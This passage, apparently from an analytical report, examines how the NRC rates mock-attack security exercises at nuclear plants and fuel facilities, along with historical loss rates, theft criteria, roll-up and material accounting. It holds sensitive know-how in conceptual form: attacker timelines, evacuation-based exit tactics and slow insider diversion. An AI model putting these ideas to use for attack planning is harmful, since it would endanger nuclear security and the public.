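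Inspectors would surely not ignore such a result. The chapter lets NRC managers look further into flaws in a protective strategy that the rating process does not capture properly. The situation should be rare, because the attackers follow an approved plan. Anyone borrowing this criterion could avoid the problem by counting the loss of *any* complete target set as a failure.

### Green findings and repeat exercises

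When inspectors find that a power plant has fallen short of a requirement, the NRC generally rates the problem by color. Green means very low significance, White low to moderate, Yellow substantial and Red high. A Green finding is closed once the licensee corrects the problem. A more serious finding can lead to extra inspections and, in extreme cases, an order to shut the plant down.

Under the January 2026 text, an ineffective exercise was always a Green finding. The NRC had already rated as Green every ineffective exercise from 2018 through 2025.

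After an ineffective exercise, the NRC reviewed the licensee's corrective measures and ran another exercise at the plant. Its practice was to review serious deficiencies promptly and, where appropriate, have temporary measures put in place while the licensee worked on a permanent fix.

If the guards also lost the repeat exercise, inspectors were to consider whether the corrections had failed or contributed to the loss, and whether a new problem had caused it. The NRC could then run another exercise, but it did not automatically rate a second loss above Green.

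An indeterminate exercise had no automatic color, and the follow-up depended on how much the inspectors had learned:

- If they had no usable observations, the NRC had to run another exercise.
- If they had some, but several guards had performed badly or there were serious problems with the controllers, the NRC could observe an exercise run by the licensee.
- If the problems were limited to individual guards or less serious controller errors, a review of the corrective measures could be enough.

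The guard with the hunch would probably fall under the last of these, so her plant might never have to show that its planned defense worked.

The repeat exercise was probably a bigger burden for a licensee than the Green finding, but it was a weak check on whether the licensee had fixed anything. In the earlier three-sensor example, the licensee's slower guards would win a repeat of the same attack about three times in four even if the licensee changed nothing after a loss. The review of corrective measures was therefore at least as important as the second result, because it could show whether the licensee had found out why it lost the first exercise.

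### Why a simulated meltdown rated so low

An ineffective exercise means that attackers within the design basis threat (DBT) found a way, at least in simulation, to cause core damage or expose spent fuel. A rating of "very low significance" is surprising for such a result. The chapter on exercise results doesn't explain the rating, but other NRC documents suggest several possible reasons.

One is that the colors are meant to guide oversight. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026), security problems are rated to catch declining performance early enough for inspectors to step in before it becomes unacceptable. An ineffective exercise already led to a review and another exercise whatever its color, so a higher rating was not needed to get the NRC's attention. But a higher rating would have allowed stronger measures, such as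 supplemental inspections.

Another is that a loss may partly reflect the pauses and simulations in the test, as King argued.

In 2016, the Commission took the view that "high assurance" of protection means the same as "reasonable assurance", and that security rules should not aim for zero risk. It explicitly applied this reading to the force-on-force program, according to the NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). If some risk is acceptable, a plant can be adequately protected and still occasionally lose an exercise.

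Even guards who would win 19 exercises in 20 will sometimes lose, so one loss does not prove that a plant's defenses are inadequate. But this does not justify giving every loss the same rating. A loss might be bad luck if a guard's radio failed at a bad moment. If the plant lost because its plan leaves a whole target set unguarded, it would probably lose again whenever attackers chose that target set.

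The NRC makes this kind of distinction when inspectors find a weakness without an exercise. The NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), in effect since 9 July, combines the impact of a weakness with how easily attackers could discover and exploit it. For weaknesses in a protective strategy that nobody had previously identified, the ratings are:

| What attackers could compromise | Hard to exploit (level I) | Intermediate (level II) | Easy to exploit (level III) |
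|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of a target set | Green | Green | Green |
| A complete target set, but the strategy can respond | Green | Green | White |
| A complete target set, and the strategy cannot prevent it | Green | White | Yellow |

At the invented plant, guards who hold the water, one train's pump and the other train's power supply leave {EA, PB, O} undefended. Suppose the plan has had this gap for two years, but only protected documents reveal it. A flaw that has been in a plan for more than a year counts as level III, and one that appears only in protected security documents counts as level I. Inspectors average the two and get level II. The attackers could destroy a complete target set and the strategy could not prevent it, so the finding is White.

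If mock attackers had used the same gap to win an exercise in early 2026, the finding for the lost exercise would have been Green. A licensee could therefore get a worse rating if an inspector found the gap by reading the plan than if mock attackers used it to win an exercise.

The contrast is even sharper for unattended openings, such as drains and ducts. Under the July process, an opening that gives undetected access to the protected area can be a Yellow finding if no barrier or sensor stands between it and a complete target set. The finding stays Green if the opening results from unplanned work and lasts less than a week, because attackers would find it hard to plan an attack that relies on a temporary opening.

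A Green rating makes more sense for a lost exercise if the cause was an isolated mistake. Attackers cannot plan on a guard tripping on the stairs, so even a mistake with severe consequences might be only level I. But every defeat got the flat Green rating, as if an isolated mistake had caused it. The July approach would have been better for exercises too, although inspectors would have had to establish why the guards lost, and licensees would have had more reason to dispute the finding.

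The NRC has had trouble rating the severity of security problems since it introduced color ratings. Its first process for physical protection, issued in April 2000, proved unsuitable for assessing inspection findings, and the Commission had approved an interim replacement by early 2001, according to the revision history of the NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026). Analysts can estimate how much a broken pump raises the probability of core damage, but nobody has comparable figures for how often terrorists will attack, so the July process relies on descriptions and examples instead of probabilities.

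### The decision to drop the verdict

The Commission's April 2026 decision to focus exercise outcomes on learning, which Safford recorded in a single phrase, adopted a more detailed staff proposal.

Under that proposal, losing an exercise is no longer a finding in itself, and the NRC stops using the words "effective" and "ineffective". Inspectors still evaluate the guards' performance and document the results. The licensee enters any weaknesses in its own corrective action program, and the NRC checks a sample of the corrections during routine inspections. Inspectors can still issue findings for other failures they uncover during an exercise.

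King estimated that the change would save only about two hours of paperwork per case. The staff's main argument for it was that the labels had created a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over scenario planning. A licensee that expects a verdict has a reason to resist a difficult scenario beforehand and to blame artificial conditions afterward. Without a verdict, it might accept harder tests and be more open about its mistakes.

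Industry representatives agreed. In comments that King quotes, they said that taking exercises out of the rating process would shift the emphasis from "pass/fail" outcomes to improving protective strategies. Groom told the American Nuclear Society's magazine that, without the labels, both sides would think about "what can we gain from the experience of the exercise".

The staff wanted the program to resemble the one for emergency preparedness exercises, in which licensees develop the scenarios and are expected to find their own deficiencies. The comparison is useful but imperfect. An emergency exercise tests many tasks, such as notifying officials and estimating radiation doses, and a licensee can do some well and others badly. A mock attack also tests many tasks, but the most important result is whether the attackers would have caused core damage.

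The argument from artificial conditions is weaker than the one about attitudes. The January text already let inspectors call an exercise indeterminate if an anomaly, such as a time-out or a bad simulation, decided the result. That class did not cover smaller distortions that left the result in doubt without clearly invalidating it, but the NRC could have widened the class instead of dropping all three classes.

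Some of what licensees call unfair may also be realistic. In a comment in the NRC's files on an earlier review of the mock attackers' tactics, one commenter argued that an unfamiliar tactic is not necessarily unfair, and that if guards cannot respond to it quickly, there is reason to doubt they could defend the plant in a real attack. The commenter had worried that the review would discourage the attackers from using a wide range of tactics, but was reassured by the conclusions of the working group that carried it out.

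The disputes are evidence that the labels mattered to licensees. A Green finding is the mildest the NRC issues, so licensees presumably disputed scenarios because they disliked being called ineffective or having to go through another exercise. That dislike would also have given them a reason to prepare. By removing the labels, the NRC may reduce both the disputes and licensees' motivation to prepare.

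### Does accountability get weaker?

One drawback King's paper lists is that the change "could be perceived as reducing licensee accountability" for correcting deficiencies, because the NRC would not issue violations for exercise outcomes. The problem is partly real, although King presents it as one of perception. Under the January text, a loss automatically led to a review of the licensee's corrections and another NRC-run exercise. Under the approved proposal, routine inspectors choose which corrections to check and might not choose those that followed a lost exercise.

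King does not say whether a clear loss would still lead to a repeat exercise. The proposal mentions repeat inspections mainly for exercises that go so wrong that the NRC cannot make the legally required evaluation of the plant's ability to defend itself. With only one exercise per visit, the NRC has less evidence to rely on if something disrupts that exercise.

Without a measure of performance that it can compare from year to year, the NRC will find it harder to follow the Commission's instruction to adjust oversight if performance declines. The number of ineffective exercises was one such measure, although a crude one. According to King, the NRC will have to change the format of its yearly report to Congress because it will no longer formally determine outcomes.

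By law, that report must still describe the results of each evaluation and any corrective action. The NRC could comply without using old labels such as "ineffective" by reporting, for example, that attackers simulated the loss of a complete target set in two exercises and of part of a target set in a third. This would preserve the most important information and restore the distinction that disappeared with the marginal class.

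The change applies only to power plants. At the two fuel facilities that hold weapons-usable material, the NRC assigns violations one of four severity levels instead of using color ratings. King wrote that the staff would pursue similar changes there where appropriate, in coordination with the facilities and Naval Reactors, the government's naval nuclear propulsion program.

### What the documents have said since July 2026

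The NRC issued its new exercise procedure on 5 June, according to its *Change Notice 26-026* (2026), but has not published the text. The NRC's *Security* (2026), the general inspection procedure in effect since 1 July, lists the new procedure as one of four for power plants. The general procedure also describes licensees' own programs for finding and fixing problems as the primary means of maintaining security, which fits the Commission's emphasis on learning.

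The NRC's basis document contains a public summary of the new exercise procedure. Inspectors are to verify that the licensee can protect its target sets against the DBT, and the inspection includes a demonstration that the strategy works. The summary does not list any classes of outcome. Inspectors will probably still judge whether the strategy worked, even if they no longer label the result, because they could hardly verify it otherwise.

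The documents on rating findings mostly indicate that lost exercises no longer have their own rating. In 2022 the NRC described a four-part security rating process, with Part II for exercises. The July 2026 version of the NRC's technical basis has only Parts I, III and IV. The main chapter on security ratings also omits Part II, although the section on appeals still mentions force-on-force.

However, the inspection manual's table of contents, updated on 28 August, still lists the exercise chapter with its date of September 2025 (NRC, 2026). The chapter is not marked "reference only", the designation that the NRC gave the old exercise procedure in July (NRC, *Change Notice 26-034*, 2026). The NRC has most likely stopped using the chapter but has not formally withdrawn it. A licensee that lost an exercise in late 2026 would therefore probably not have received a Green finding for the loss itself.

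Inspectors can still issue a finding if they trace the loss to a *performance deficiency*, which means the licensee failed to meet a requirement or a standard it set for itself, and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented that failure. Sending untrained guards on shift is a performance deficiency, and relying on a plan with an obvious gap might be, but a licensee can also lose to a skilled attacking team without having one.

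The new arrangement could be stricter than the old one for some losses. If an exercise exposed the undefended target set {EA, PB, O}, and inspectors concluded that the licensee should have noticed it, they could rate the gap itself under the July process. The rating would be White instead of Green, or Yellow if attackers could easily have found and exploited the gap.

The new arrangement is more lenient when several small failures combine. Suppose an alarm operator hesitates for 15 seconds, one guard is out of position and a gate sticks. None of these would matter much alone, but together they let the attackers destroy the whole target set. The NRC does not allow inspectors to combine separate deficiencies into a more significant one, so each would probably be rated minor or Green. Under the January text, the NRC would at least have recorded that the guards lost the target set, and would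 have tested them again.

In rare cases, when the ordinary process cannot assess a situation adequately, inspectors can use a separate process that relies on qualitative judgment. Such situations include "significant and substantive failures" to carry out a strategy that can defend against the DBT. A disastrous exercise might qualify, but inspectors would first have to consult a senior risk analyst and hold a planning meeting. The loss of a complete target set no longer triggers a fixed response by itself.

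## What the exercises have found

In the 1990s, mock attackers beat the guards in at least one exercise at nearly half of the nuclear plants the NRC tested. From 2023 through 2025, they won about one in 35 individual exercises. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because attackers in the 1990s had several chances to win at each plant. Even when the figures are adjusted for this, guards appear to lose much less often than they used to.

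### The 1990s program

From 1991 to 2001, the NRC tested plants through the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation (OSRE). Critics such as Lyman still cite its best-known result, that guards at 27 of the first 57 plants, or 47 percent, could not stop the mock attackers. NRC documents confirm both numbers, but NRC officials disagreed about what the 27 plants had done wrong.

In a letter to Representative Edward Markey on 3 May 1999, NRC Chairman Shirley Jackson wrote that the teams had found "weaknesses" at 27 of 57 sites, and that only some of these involved a failure to keep attackers away from vital equipment. David Orrik, who had attended almost all of the tests, gave a harsher account at a public meeting two days later. He counted a failure when attackers realistically reached a critical target set and simulated sabotaging it, and said this had happened about 40 times at the 27 plants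 (transcript in NRC, *Briefing on Safeguards Performance Assessment*, 1999).

Richard Rosano, who headed the NRC's reactor safeguards section, read the same reports and found significant vulnerabilities at only 6 or 7 percent of plants, or about four. He thought the 47 percent figure might mislead the public, because the tests gave no credit for what operators and the remaining safety systems could do after the attackers reached their target. Orrik acknowledged that his team had not been allowed to consider this. He said that the loss of some target sets would inevitably have led to a large release of radiation, but that the loss of others very likely would not have. The 47 percent figure is therefore a reasonable measure of how often guards failed, but Lyman overstates the results when he writes that the attackers achieved a meltdown in every case.

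The best independent check is GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003). GAO reviewed the reports on all 80 evaluations, which covered 68 sites, 12 of them twice. In 29 evaluations (36 percent), the guards failed to defeat the attackers in at least one exercise. That rate is much closer to Orrik's figure than to Rosano's.

If GAO and Orrik counted failures the same way, only two of the 29 came from the last 23 evaluations. Plants may have learned from earlier tests. Samuel Collins, another NRC official at the 1999 meeting, said that licensees hired consultants to run rehearsals and copied the best features of plants that had already been evaluated. The NRC also changed the rules partway through, so better preparation may not be the whole explanation.

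### Cancellation and return

NRC managers canceled the program in 1998 to save money and reduce the burden on licensees. Eleven sites had not yet been tested. The commissioners never voted on the cancellation separately, and they were not told that the budget they approved included it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (1998) put the program's cost to the NRC at $90,000 a year, while a single plant could spend between $140,000 and $800,000 preparing for an exercise.

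Orrik and several colleagues filed formal objections, and the NRC appointed a panel to consider them. Gillespie, Ten Eyck and Beach (1998), in *Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View*, identified a contradiction in the rules. Most plants were following their approved security plans, but this did not necessarily mean they could stop the attackers in the design basis threat (DBT). The plans differed from what the exercises showed to be necessary in the number of guards and how they responded. Because the plants had complied with their plans, the NRC issued no violations for the weaknesses it found, although it reported that licensees had corrected all of them.

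The panel nevertheless recommended suspending the exercises until the NRC resolved the contradiction. It worried that the improvements plants made for the tests might amount to new requirements, which the NRC must justify before imposing. This was a reasonable legal concern, but suspending the exercises would have removed the best evidence that the approved plans were inadequate.

The cancellation became public in early November 1998. On 4 November the NRC (1998) called press reports about it misleading because other security inspections were continuing. On 10 November Jackson ordered the program reinstated, and the NRC (1998) announced that it would start with the 11 untested sites.

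When exercises resumed in April 1999, the NRC told plants to use only the guards promised in their security plans. Backup guards had to start from wherever they were during their ordinary duties, such as the cafeteria. Operators also took part, so inspectors could consider how their actions might have changed the outcome. GAO dates the ban on extra guards to November 2000, so the NRC may not have enforced it consistently at first. The program ended permanently after the September 11 attacks.

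### The recent record

The redesigned exercises that began in 2004 have produced far fewer defeats. Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Plant Security Report for 2012*, counted one plant "destroyed" in a simulated attack in 2012. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* reported one failure in 23 exercises in 2014.

For 2018 through 2025, the NRC reported yearly totals of 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 2 ineffective exercises, in which the guards lost. The table gives fuller results for 2023 through 2025, taken from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2023 and its reports for 2024 and 2025.

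| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 18 | 19 | 18 | 55 |
| Completed exercises | 35 | 38 | 33 | 106 |
| Effective | 33 | 34 | 30 | 97 |
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ineffective | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Indeterminate | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Lyman agrees that performance has improved significantly since the 1990s but estimates that 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year. The three ineffective exercises came from at most three of the 55 inspections, or about 5 percent, so recent results are at the low end of his range.

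Inspectors also find problems in exercises that the guards win. Force-on-force inspections at power plants produced five findings in 2025, and apparently only two of them came from the two ineffective exercises.

No exercise results for 2026 appear to be public. The NRC has reported that it finished an inspection at the River Bend plant in Louisiana in the first quarter, but it has not reported the result. A government shutdown and an unplanned outage had delayed the inspection from 2025.

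### What the numbers can support

Two losses in 33 exercises is a loss rate of 6 percent. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 20 percent, so the guards could lose almost never or as often as one attack in five. Combining the three years narrows the interval to between 0.6 and 8 percent.

These intervals are valid only if the exercises are independent and guards have the same chance of losing each one, and neither condition holds. Two exercises at the same plant usually test the same protective strategy, so 33 exercises provide less information than exercises at 33 separate plants would. Inspectors also aimed the scenarios at weak points, which should have made losses more common than in a random sample of possible attacks. But guards knew which week to expect an attack, and that should have reduced their losses. Nobody outside the NRC can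 tell which effect was larger.

Changes from year to year are even less informative. If plants lost an average of one exercise a year and nothing changed, there would still, by chance, be two or more losses in about a quarter of years and none in more than a third. The rise from zero losses in 2024 to two in 2025 is therefore no evidence that security got worse.

An average for the whole industry is also weak evidence about any one plant. If 54 of 60 plants never lost an exercise and the other six lost half of theirs, the average loss rate would be 5 percent. Attackers who found out which six plants were weak would still have an even chance of winning at any of them.

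Each plant has too few exercises for its results alone to be conclusive. The table shows how often guards would win every exercise in a visit, assuming the exercises are independent.

| Chance of losing each exercise | Win one of one | Win two of two | Win four of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 95 percent | 90 percent | 81 percent |
| 20 percent | 80 percent | 64 percent | 41 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent | 6 percent |

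A defense that would lose one attack in five is a poor defense for a nuclear reactor, but it would win both exercises in a two-exercise visit 64 percent of the time. Since January 2026 the NRC has run one exercise per visit, which the same defense would win 80 percent of the time. To rule out a loss rate of 20 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, a plant would need to win 14 exercises in a row. At one exercise every three years, that would take about 40 years, and the guards, the equipment and the attackers' methods would change in the meantime.

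An exercise the defenders lose can be much more informative than one they win. If the attackers win because the protective strategy leaves a target set undefended, one exercise is enough to reveal the problem. Exercises are therefore better at finding specific weaknesses than at certifying that a plant is secure.

### Fewer chances to lose

Part of the apparent improvement comes from running fewer exercises per visit. According to Rosano, each OSRE visit tested four target sets. If that meant four exercises, the first 57 evaluations included 228 exercises, and the attackers won roughly 40 of them, or about 18 percent. The security manager at the San Onofre plant in California remembered "five or six scenarios", which would put the rate as low as 12 percent.

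A plant with a 20 percent chance of losing each exercise would lose at least one in 59 percent of visits with four exercises, 36 percent of visits with two, and 20 percent of visits with one. Going from four exercises to one would therefore cut the share of plants that fail by about two-thirds without any improvement in security.

This cannot explain the whole decline, because the loss rate per exercise also fell, from somewhere between 12 and 18 percent to about 3 percent in 2023–2025. Counting all five indeterminate exercises as losses would raise the recent rate only to 7.5 percent.

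### Better defenses or easier tests?

Better defenses are probably a large part of the answer. After September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to strengthen their guard forces and barriers, and in April 2003 it issued a tougher DBT. GAO reported in 2006 that plants had made substantial changes to meet it, although inspectors still found problems.

The 1990s tests were also easier on the guards. The attackers, who sometimes included plant managers, had no training in attack, and both sides usually carried rubber guns. (Lyman writes that the NRC supplied the attackers, but according to Jackson's letter and GAO, licensees did.) An NRC official told GAO that in 52 of the first 55 evaluations, plants had used more guards than their security plans called for, an average of 80 percent more. Today's guards face trained attackers and a tougher DBT but lose less often, so they have probably become better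 at defending their plants.

Advance notice is a poor explanation for the decline, because plants in the 1990s also had months of it. GAO reported up to 12 months, and Orrik said six to ten. But notice can make a plant's security look better than it is day to day. GAO compared 45 evaluations in which plants had added guards, training, barriers or defensive positions with 35 in which it found no sign of such additions. Guards lost at least one exercise in 22 percent of the evaluations with additions and 54 percent of the others.

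A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but extra preparation may not explain all of it, since plants that prepared harder may have been better run to begin with. The two groups also overlap, because the reports mentioned extra guards in only 11 cases and the NRC official said there were many more. Still, the comparison is a good reason to check whether defenses in an exercise match those on an ordinary night. An NRC official also told GAO that licensees could return to their previous level of security afterward, since the NRC could hold them only to their plans.

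Easier scenarios are harder to rule out. The OSRE exercises never used everything the DBT allowed. The official in charge told GAO that doing so would have let the attackers win too often, which might have led to the program's elimination. Officials under that pressure can keep the failure rate down by making the scenarios easier. The 2003 DBT raised the limit on what attackers could bring, but the public cannot see how close to that limit the scenarios have come since.

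Changes in what counts as a loss may also have contributed to the decline, since each operator action that a licensee adds to a target set gives attackers more to defeat. The number of target sets that have gained such actions is not public. In 1999 Rosano's staff also wanted to define target sets by radiation dose, but that idea probably explains little of the decline, because the regulation for existing plants still refers to core damage.

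### What evidence could settle the question

The most direct way to test whether a plant's defenses have improved since the 1990s would be to repeat an attack that its guards failed to stop then, with the same number of attackers, the same equipment and the same rules for judging the result. Repeating a few standard scenarios every cycle would allow the same comparison in the future, provided that guards could not memorize them.

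An analyst would need the loss rate at each level of difficulty to find out whether scenarios have become easier. A falling loss rate against equally hard attacks would be evidence of better defenses. If the rate at each level stayed the same while the mix shifted toward easier attacks, the overall loss rate would fall even though defenses had not improved.

Unannounced drills that cover only part of the response, such as the time guards take to reach their positions after an alarm, could measure the effect of advance notice. If guards are much slower in these drills than in the announced exercise, the exercise result overstates how well they would do in a real attack. Staffing records would show whether the plant had put more or better guards on the exercise shift.

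The NRC could separate changes in the rules from changes in security by judging the old exercises against today's target sets. Rosano said in 1999 that a task force would reexamine past reports to see whether operators could have prevented serious damage. Such a review could show how many of the roughly 40 losses would still count as losses.

The NRC has much of the necessary information but withholds it, including the OSRE reports and the details of recent exercises. There are good reasons to keep a plant's weaknesses secret, but they apply less to totals for the whole industry. GAO drew its comparison of reinforced and ordinary defenses from restricted reports and published it without naming the plants. The NRC could do the same with loss rates by difficulty. It would have to combine several years of results, because there are only one or two losses a year and even an annual total might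 reveal which plant lost.

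## How exercises against theft are judged

Saboteurs at a reactor win once they destroy the last element of a target set. Thieves who have picked up nuclear material still have to get away with it, so guards who lose the vault can still save the material. An exercise against theft therefore needs a rule for when the theft is complete, which could be when the attackers get hold of the material, when they leave the building or when they leave the site. The choice of rule can determine whether the guards win or lose.

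### How much material counts

According to eCFR's *§ 73.2 Definitions*, a formula quantity is 5,000 grams or more of strategic special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium enriched to at least 20 percent), calculated as:

grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Two kilograms of plutonium therefore count as much as five kilograms of uranium-235. If thieves took 900 grams of plutonium and highly enriched uranium containing 3,000 grams of uranium-235, the total would be 3,000 + (2.5 × 900) = 5,250 grams, which is a formula quantity. With 700 grams of plutonium, the total would be 4,750 grams, less than a formula quantity.

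A formula quantity is also called a Category I quantity. Category II covers smaller amounts, down to just over 1,000 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 500 grams of plutonium, and Category III starts at just over 15 grams of either.

Thieves may be able to collect a Category I quantity from several smaller stores, which the Department of Energy (DOE) calls *roll-up*. Suppose a site keeps highly enriched uranium containing 2,500 grams of uranium-235 in room A, 2,000 in room B and 3,000 in room C. No single room holds a formula quantity (5,000 grams), and A and B together hold 4,500 grams. But A and C together hold 5,500 grams, and B and C hold exactly 5,000. The combinations {A, C} and {B, C} work much like target sets. Both include room C, so guards who keep thieves out of room C prevent the theft of a formula quantity.

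A partial loss is worse in a theft than in sabotage, though. Attackers who destroy all but one element of a target set have not damaged the core, but thieves who empty rooms A and B have 4,500 grams of weapons-usable uranium and may find the rest elsewhere. The formula quantity determines how strictly a licensee must guard a site, but it is a poor test of whether a particular theft did harm.

DOE's rules on roll-up have become more flexible. The *Physical Protection Program* order (2021) required sites to protect smaller stores at the higher level wherever roll-up was credible. The *Safeguards and Security Program* order (2026), which replaced it in August, lets the responsible federal official decide which arrangements of material need a roll-up analysis and how rigorous that analysis must be.

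### Into the vault and out again

Thieves have to reach the material, take it, leave the building and leave the site. The table gives invented times for an attack on a vault at a fuel facility.

| Step | Time needed | Time left when the step begins |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the perimeter and reach the vault | 80 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Break into the vault and take the material | 140 seconds | 240 seconds |
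| Carry it out of the building | 40 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Cross the yard and the perimeter | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |

If the guards need 90 seconds to respond, someone must detect the thieves within 130 seconds, while they are still breaking into the vault, to stop them before they get the material at 220 seconds. To stop them before they leave the site, detection can come as late as 230 seconds, ten seconds after they get the material. Counting the theft as successful only when the thieves leave the site, rather than when they get the material, gives the guards another 100 seconds without any change to the site.

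Saboteurs trying to blow up equipment in the same vault could skip the last two steps. An alarm after 225 seconds would give guards time to stop the thieves but not the saboteurs. Guards who catch the thieves in the yard can undo the theft because the material, unlike copied data, is in only one place at a time. Guards at a reactor cannot reverse the loss of a target set.

The regulation for fuel facilities, eCFR's *§ 73.46 Fixed site physical protection systems, subsystems, components, and procedures*, requires at least three physical barriers between thieves and the material. The inner of the two perimeter barriers must also slow people trying to get out, and guards must "intercept any person exiting with special nuclear material", whatever the amount.

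A vault holding material that could go directly into a bomb must delay thieves until responders who can defeat the design basis threat (DBT) arrive. It must also withstand any single action, such as one explosive charge, unless that action would make the material impossible to remove. A blast that buried the uranium under rubble could therefore be acceptable under the theft rules, though doing the same to a reactor's pumps could achieve a saboteur's goal.

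NRC's *Intent and Scope of the Physical Protection Upgrade Rule Requirements* (1980), a guide to the original version of these rules, describes how thieves might get out. If they relied on force or stealth, they would probably choose an emergency exit over a staffed checkpoint. They might also set off a false criticality alarm, which warns of an accidental nuclear chain reaction, to cause an evacuation that would temporarily weaken security and open routes out of the building. Or one team could pin down the guards while another completed the theft.

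The time gained by letting thieves get as far as the perimeter is therefore less certain than the table suggests. The 90-second response helps only if the guards go to the right exit. The NRC guide also says that people can pass materials through a perimeter barrier or throw them over it. It is referring to materials that intruders bring in, but a small container could be taken out the same way. Guards might then stop every thief at the fence and still lose the uranium to an accomplice outside.

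### Denial, containment and recovery

DOE, which guards much of the US government's own nuclear material, has names for the possible goals of a defense against theft. *Denial* means keeping attackers away from the material. *Containment* means keeping the material on the site, even if attackers have reached it. *Recovery* means getting it back after those defenses fail, and may require guards to retake a building or pursue the thieves.

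| What happens | Denial | Containment | Who ends up with the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards stop the thieves at the vault door | Succeeds | Succeeds | The site |
| Thieves take the material, and guards stop them in the yard | Fails | Succeeds | The site |
| Thieves leave the site, and pursuers catch them with the material | Fails | Fails | The site, after a delay |
| Attackers set off a nuclear device inside the vault | Fails | Succeeds on paper | Nobody |

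The last case shows why containment is sometimes not enough. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2005) listed both theft for use in an illegal weapon and the creation of improvised nuclear devices among the risks of Category I material. Attackers who can build a device on the spot do not need to leave, so guards waiting at the fence would not stop them.

A draft set of contractor requirements, DOE's *CRD for Physical Protection of Safeguards and Security* (1997), sets out when each strategy applies:

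- Sites must use denial where unauthorized access would create an unacceptable risk of Category I theft and could also let attackers disperse or detonate nuclear material, threaten to do so, or assemble a device on site.
- Containment is for preventing the removal of Category II or larger quantities that could roll up to Category I.
- Recovery or pursuit is required if denial or containment fails.

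The draft may differ from the rules DOE finally adopted, but a 2003 DOE standard kept the same order of strategies. It covered recapture, recovery and pursuit as the response "should containment fail" (DOE 2003, DOE-STD-1171). Recovery is a fallback in both documents. A site that planned on recovery from the start would give thieves time to hide the material, divide it or pass it on.

The 1997 draft lays down a sequence of denial, containment and recovery for nuclear material, but its strategy for classified information is to detect or deter unauthorized disclosure and removal. This makes sense, because a thief who has read a stolen document still knows its contents after it is recovered.

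DOE now leaves more of these choices to individual sites. An earlier DOE order on guard forces emphasized interruption, neutralization, denial and recovery, according to *10 CFR 73.37 vs. DOE CRDs* (2026), a comparison of transport security rules by PHMSA, the federal agency for hazardous materials shipments. DOE canceled that order on 5 August 2026. Under its replacement, each contractor develops local protection strategies for a federal official to approve and must have procedures for "fresh pursuit", the immediate chase of suspects across jurisdictional lines. Older requirements stay in force in existing contracts until the parties change them, so practice probably varied between sites in late 2026.

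The new order does not apply to activities that the NRC regulates, and the NRC's own rules set several standards at once. eCFR's *§ 73.45 Performance capabilities for fixed site physical protection systems* requires fuel facilities to prevent unauthorized access to a *material access area*, the walled and roofed space that holds the material, which amounts to denial. It also requires them to prevent unauthorized removal of material from that area, which is a form of containment. The 1980 guide, however, describes the vault's purpose as giving responders time to prevent removal "from the facility", which places the containment boundary farther out.

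In the invented attack, the thieves reach the edge of the site 60 seconds after they leave the building. Guards who stopped them in the yard would have failed to prevent removal from the material access area but would have kept the uranium on the site. The regulation requires guards to intercept the thieves there, but it does not specify whether an exercise that ended this way would be a pass.

### What mock thieves achieved at Energy Department sites

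Two DOE exercises show why the definition of attacker success matters. According to POGO, Navy SEALs "stole" enough material for several nuclear weapons in a test at the Rocky Flats production plant, a failure of containment. At a Los Alamos facility, mock terrorists had enough time to build an improvised nuclear device. That was a failure of denial, and it would have been just as serious if nothing had left the building.

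POGO also reports, citing experts who had conducted such tests, that the government failed more than half the time. The exact figure is classified, and outsiders cannot check how many exercises it covers, how strong the attackers were or what counted as a failure. This failure rate is not comparable with the NRC's recent loss rate of about 3 percent, which comes mostly from exercises against sabotage at power plants. The two examples are more useful than the percentage because they describe what the attackers achieved.

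### Finding a theft in the accounts

Mock attacks are a good test of how guards handle an armed raid, but a poor test of protection against an employee who carries out a few grams at a time. An employee who removed ten grams of uranium-235 each working day would need 500 working days to collect a formula quantity, and might never set off an intrusion alarm.

Searches are the main obstacle to this kind of theft while it is in progress. Everyone leaving a material access area must generally go through two separate searches for hidden material, and the 1980 guide calls for electronic detectors in both because a visual search can miss small amounts. Two people without access to the area must also search the trash, tools and vehicles that leave it.

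*Material accounting* can reveal a theft that the searches missed. The site keeps a running record of its material, measures what it actually has from time to time, and investigates any discrepancy. The amount apparently missing is:

inventory difference = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a site starts with 40,000 grams of uranium-235, receives 12,000 and ships 11,500. It should have 40,500 grams. If it measures 40,320, then 180 grams appear to be missing.

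This does not prove a theft, because every measurement has some error. If the error in the inventory difference has a standard deviation of 100 grams, a discrepancy of at least 180 grams in either direction would occur by chance in about 7 percent of inventories. A missing formula quantity, 5,000 grams, would be too large to mistake for measurement error. An insider who took only 100 grams between inventories might escape notice, but with an inventory every six months, would need 25 years to collect 5,000 grams.

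Accounting therefore works well against large thefts and limits slow ones, but it may reveal them late. A thief who took 5,000 grams the day after an inventory could have almost six months before the next one. The thief might also leave a substitute of similar weight in the container. DOE's 2026 order directs sites to consider this risk when they plan inventories. Tamper-indicating seals help because they let staff check, without remeasuring the contents, whether anyone has opened a container.

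DOE's order also requires sites to divide their material into *material balance areas*, each with its own account and defined boundaries. If only one area's account is short, investigators know where to start. Under the NRC's own accounting rules, general recordkeeping and reporting requirements start at one gram of uranium-235, uranium-233 or plutonium, according to eCFR. An alarm during a raid may give guards seconds to stop a thief, but investigators can use an inventory only to learn that material is missing and needs to be recovered.

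### What is public about the NRC's theft exercises

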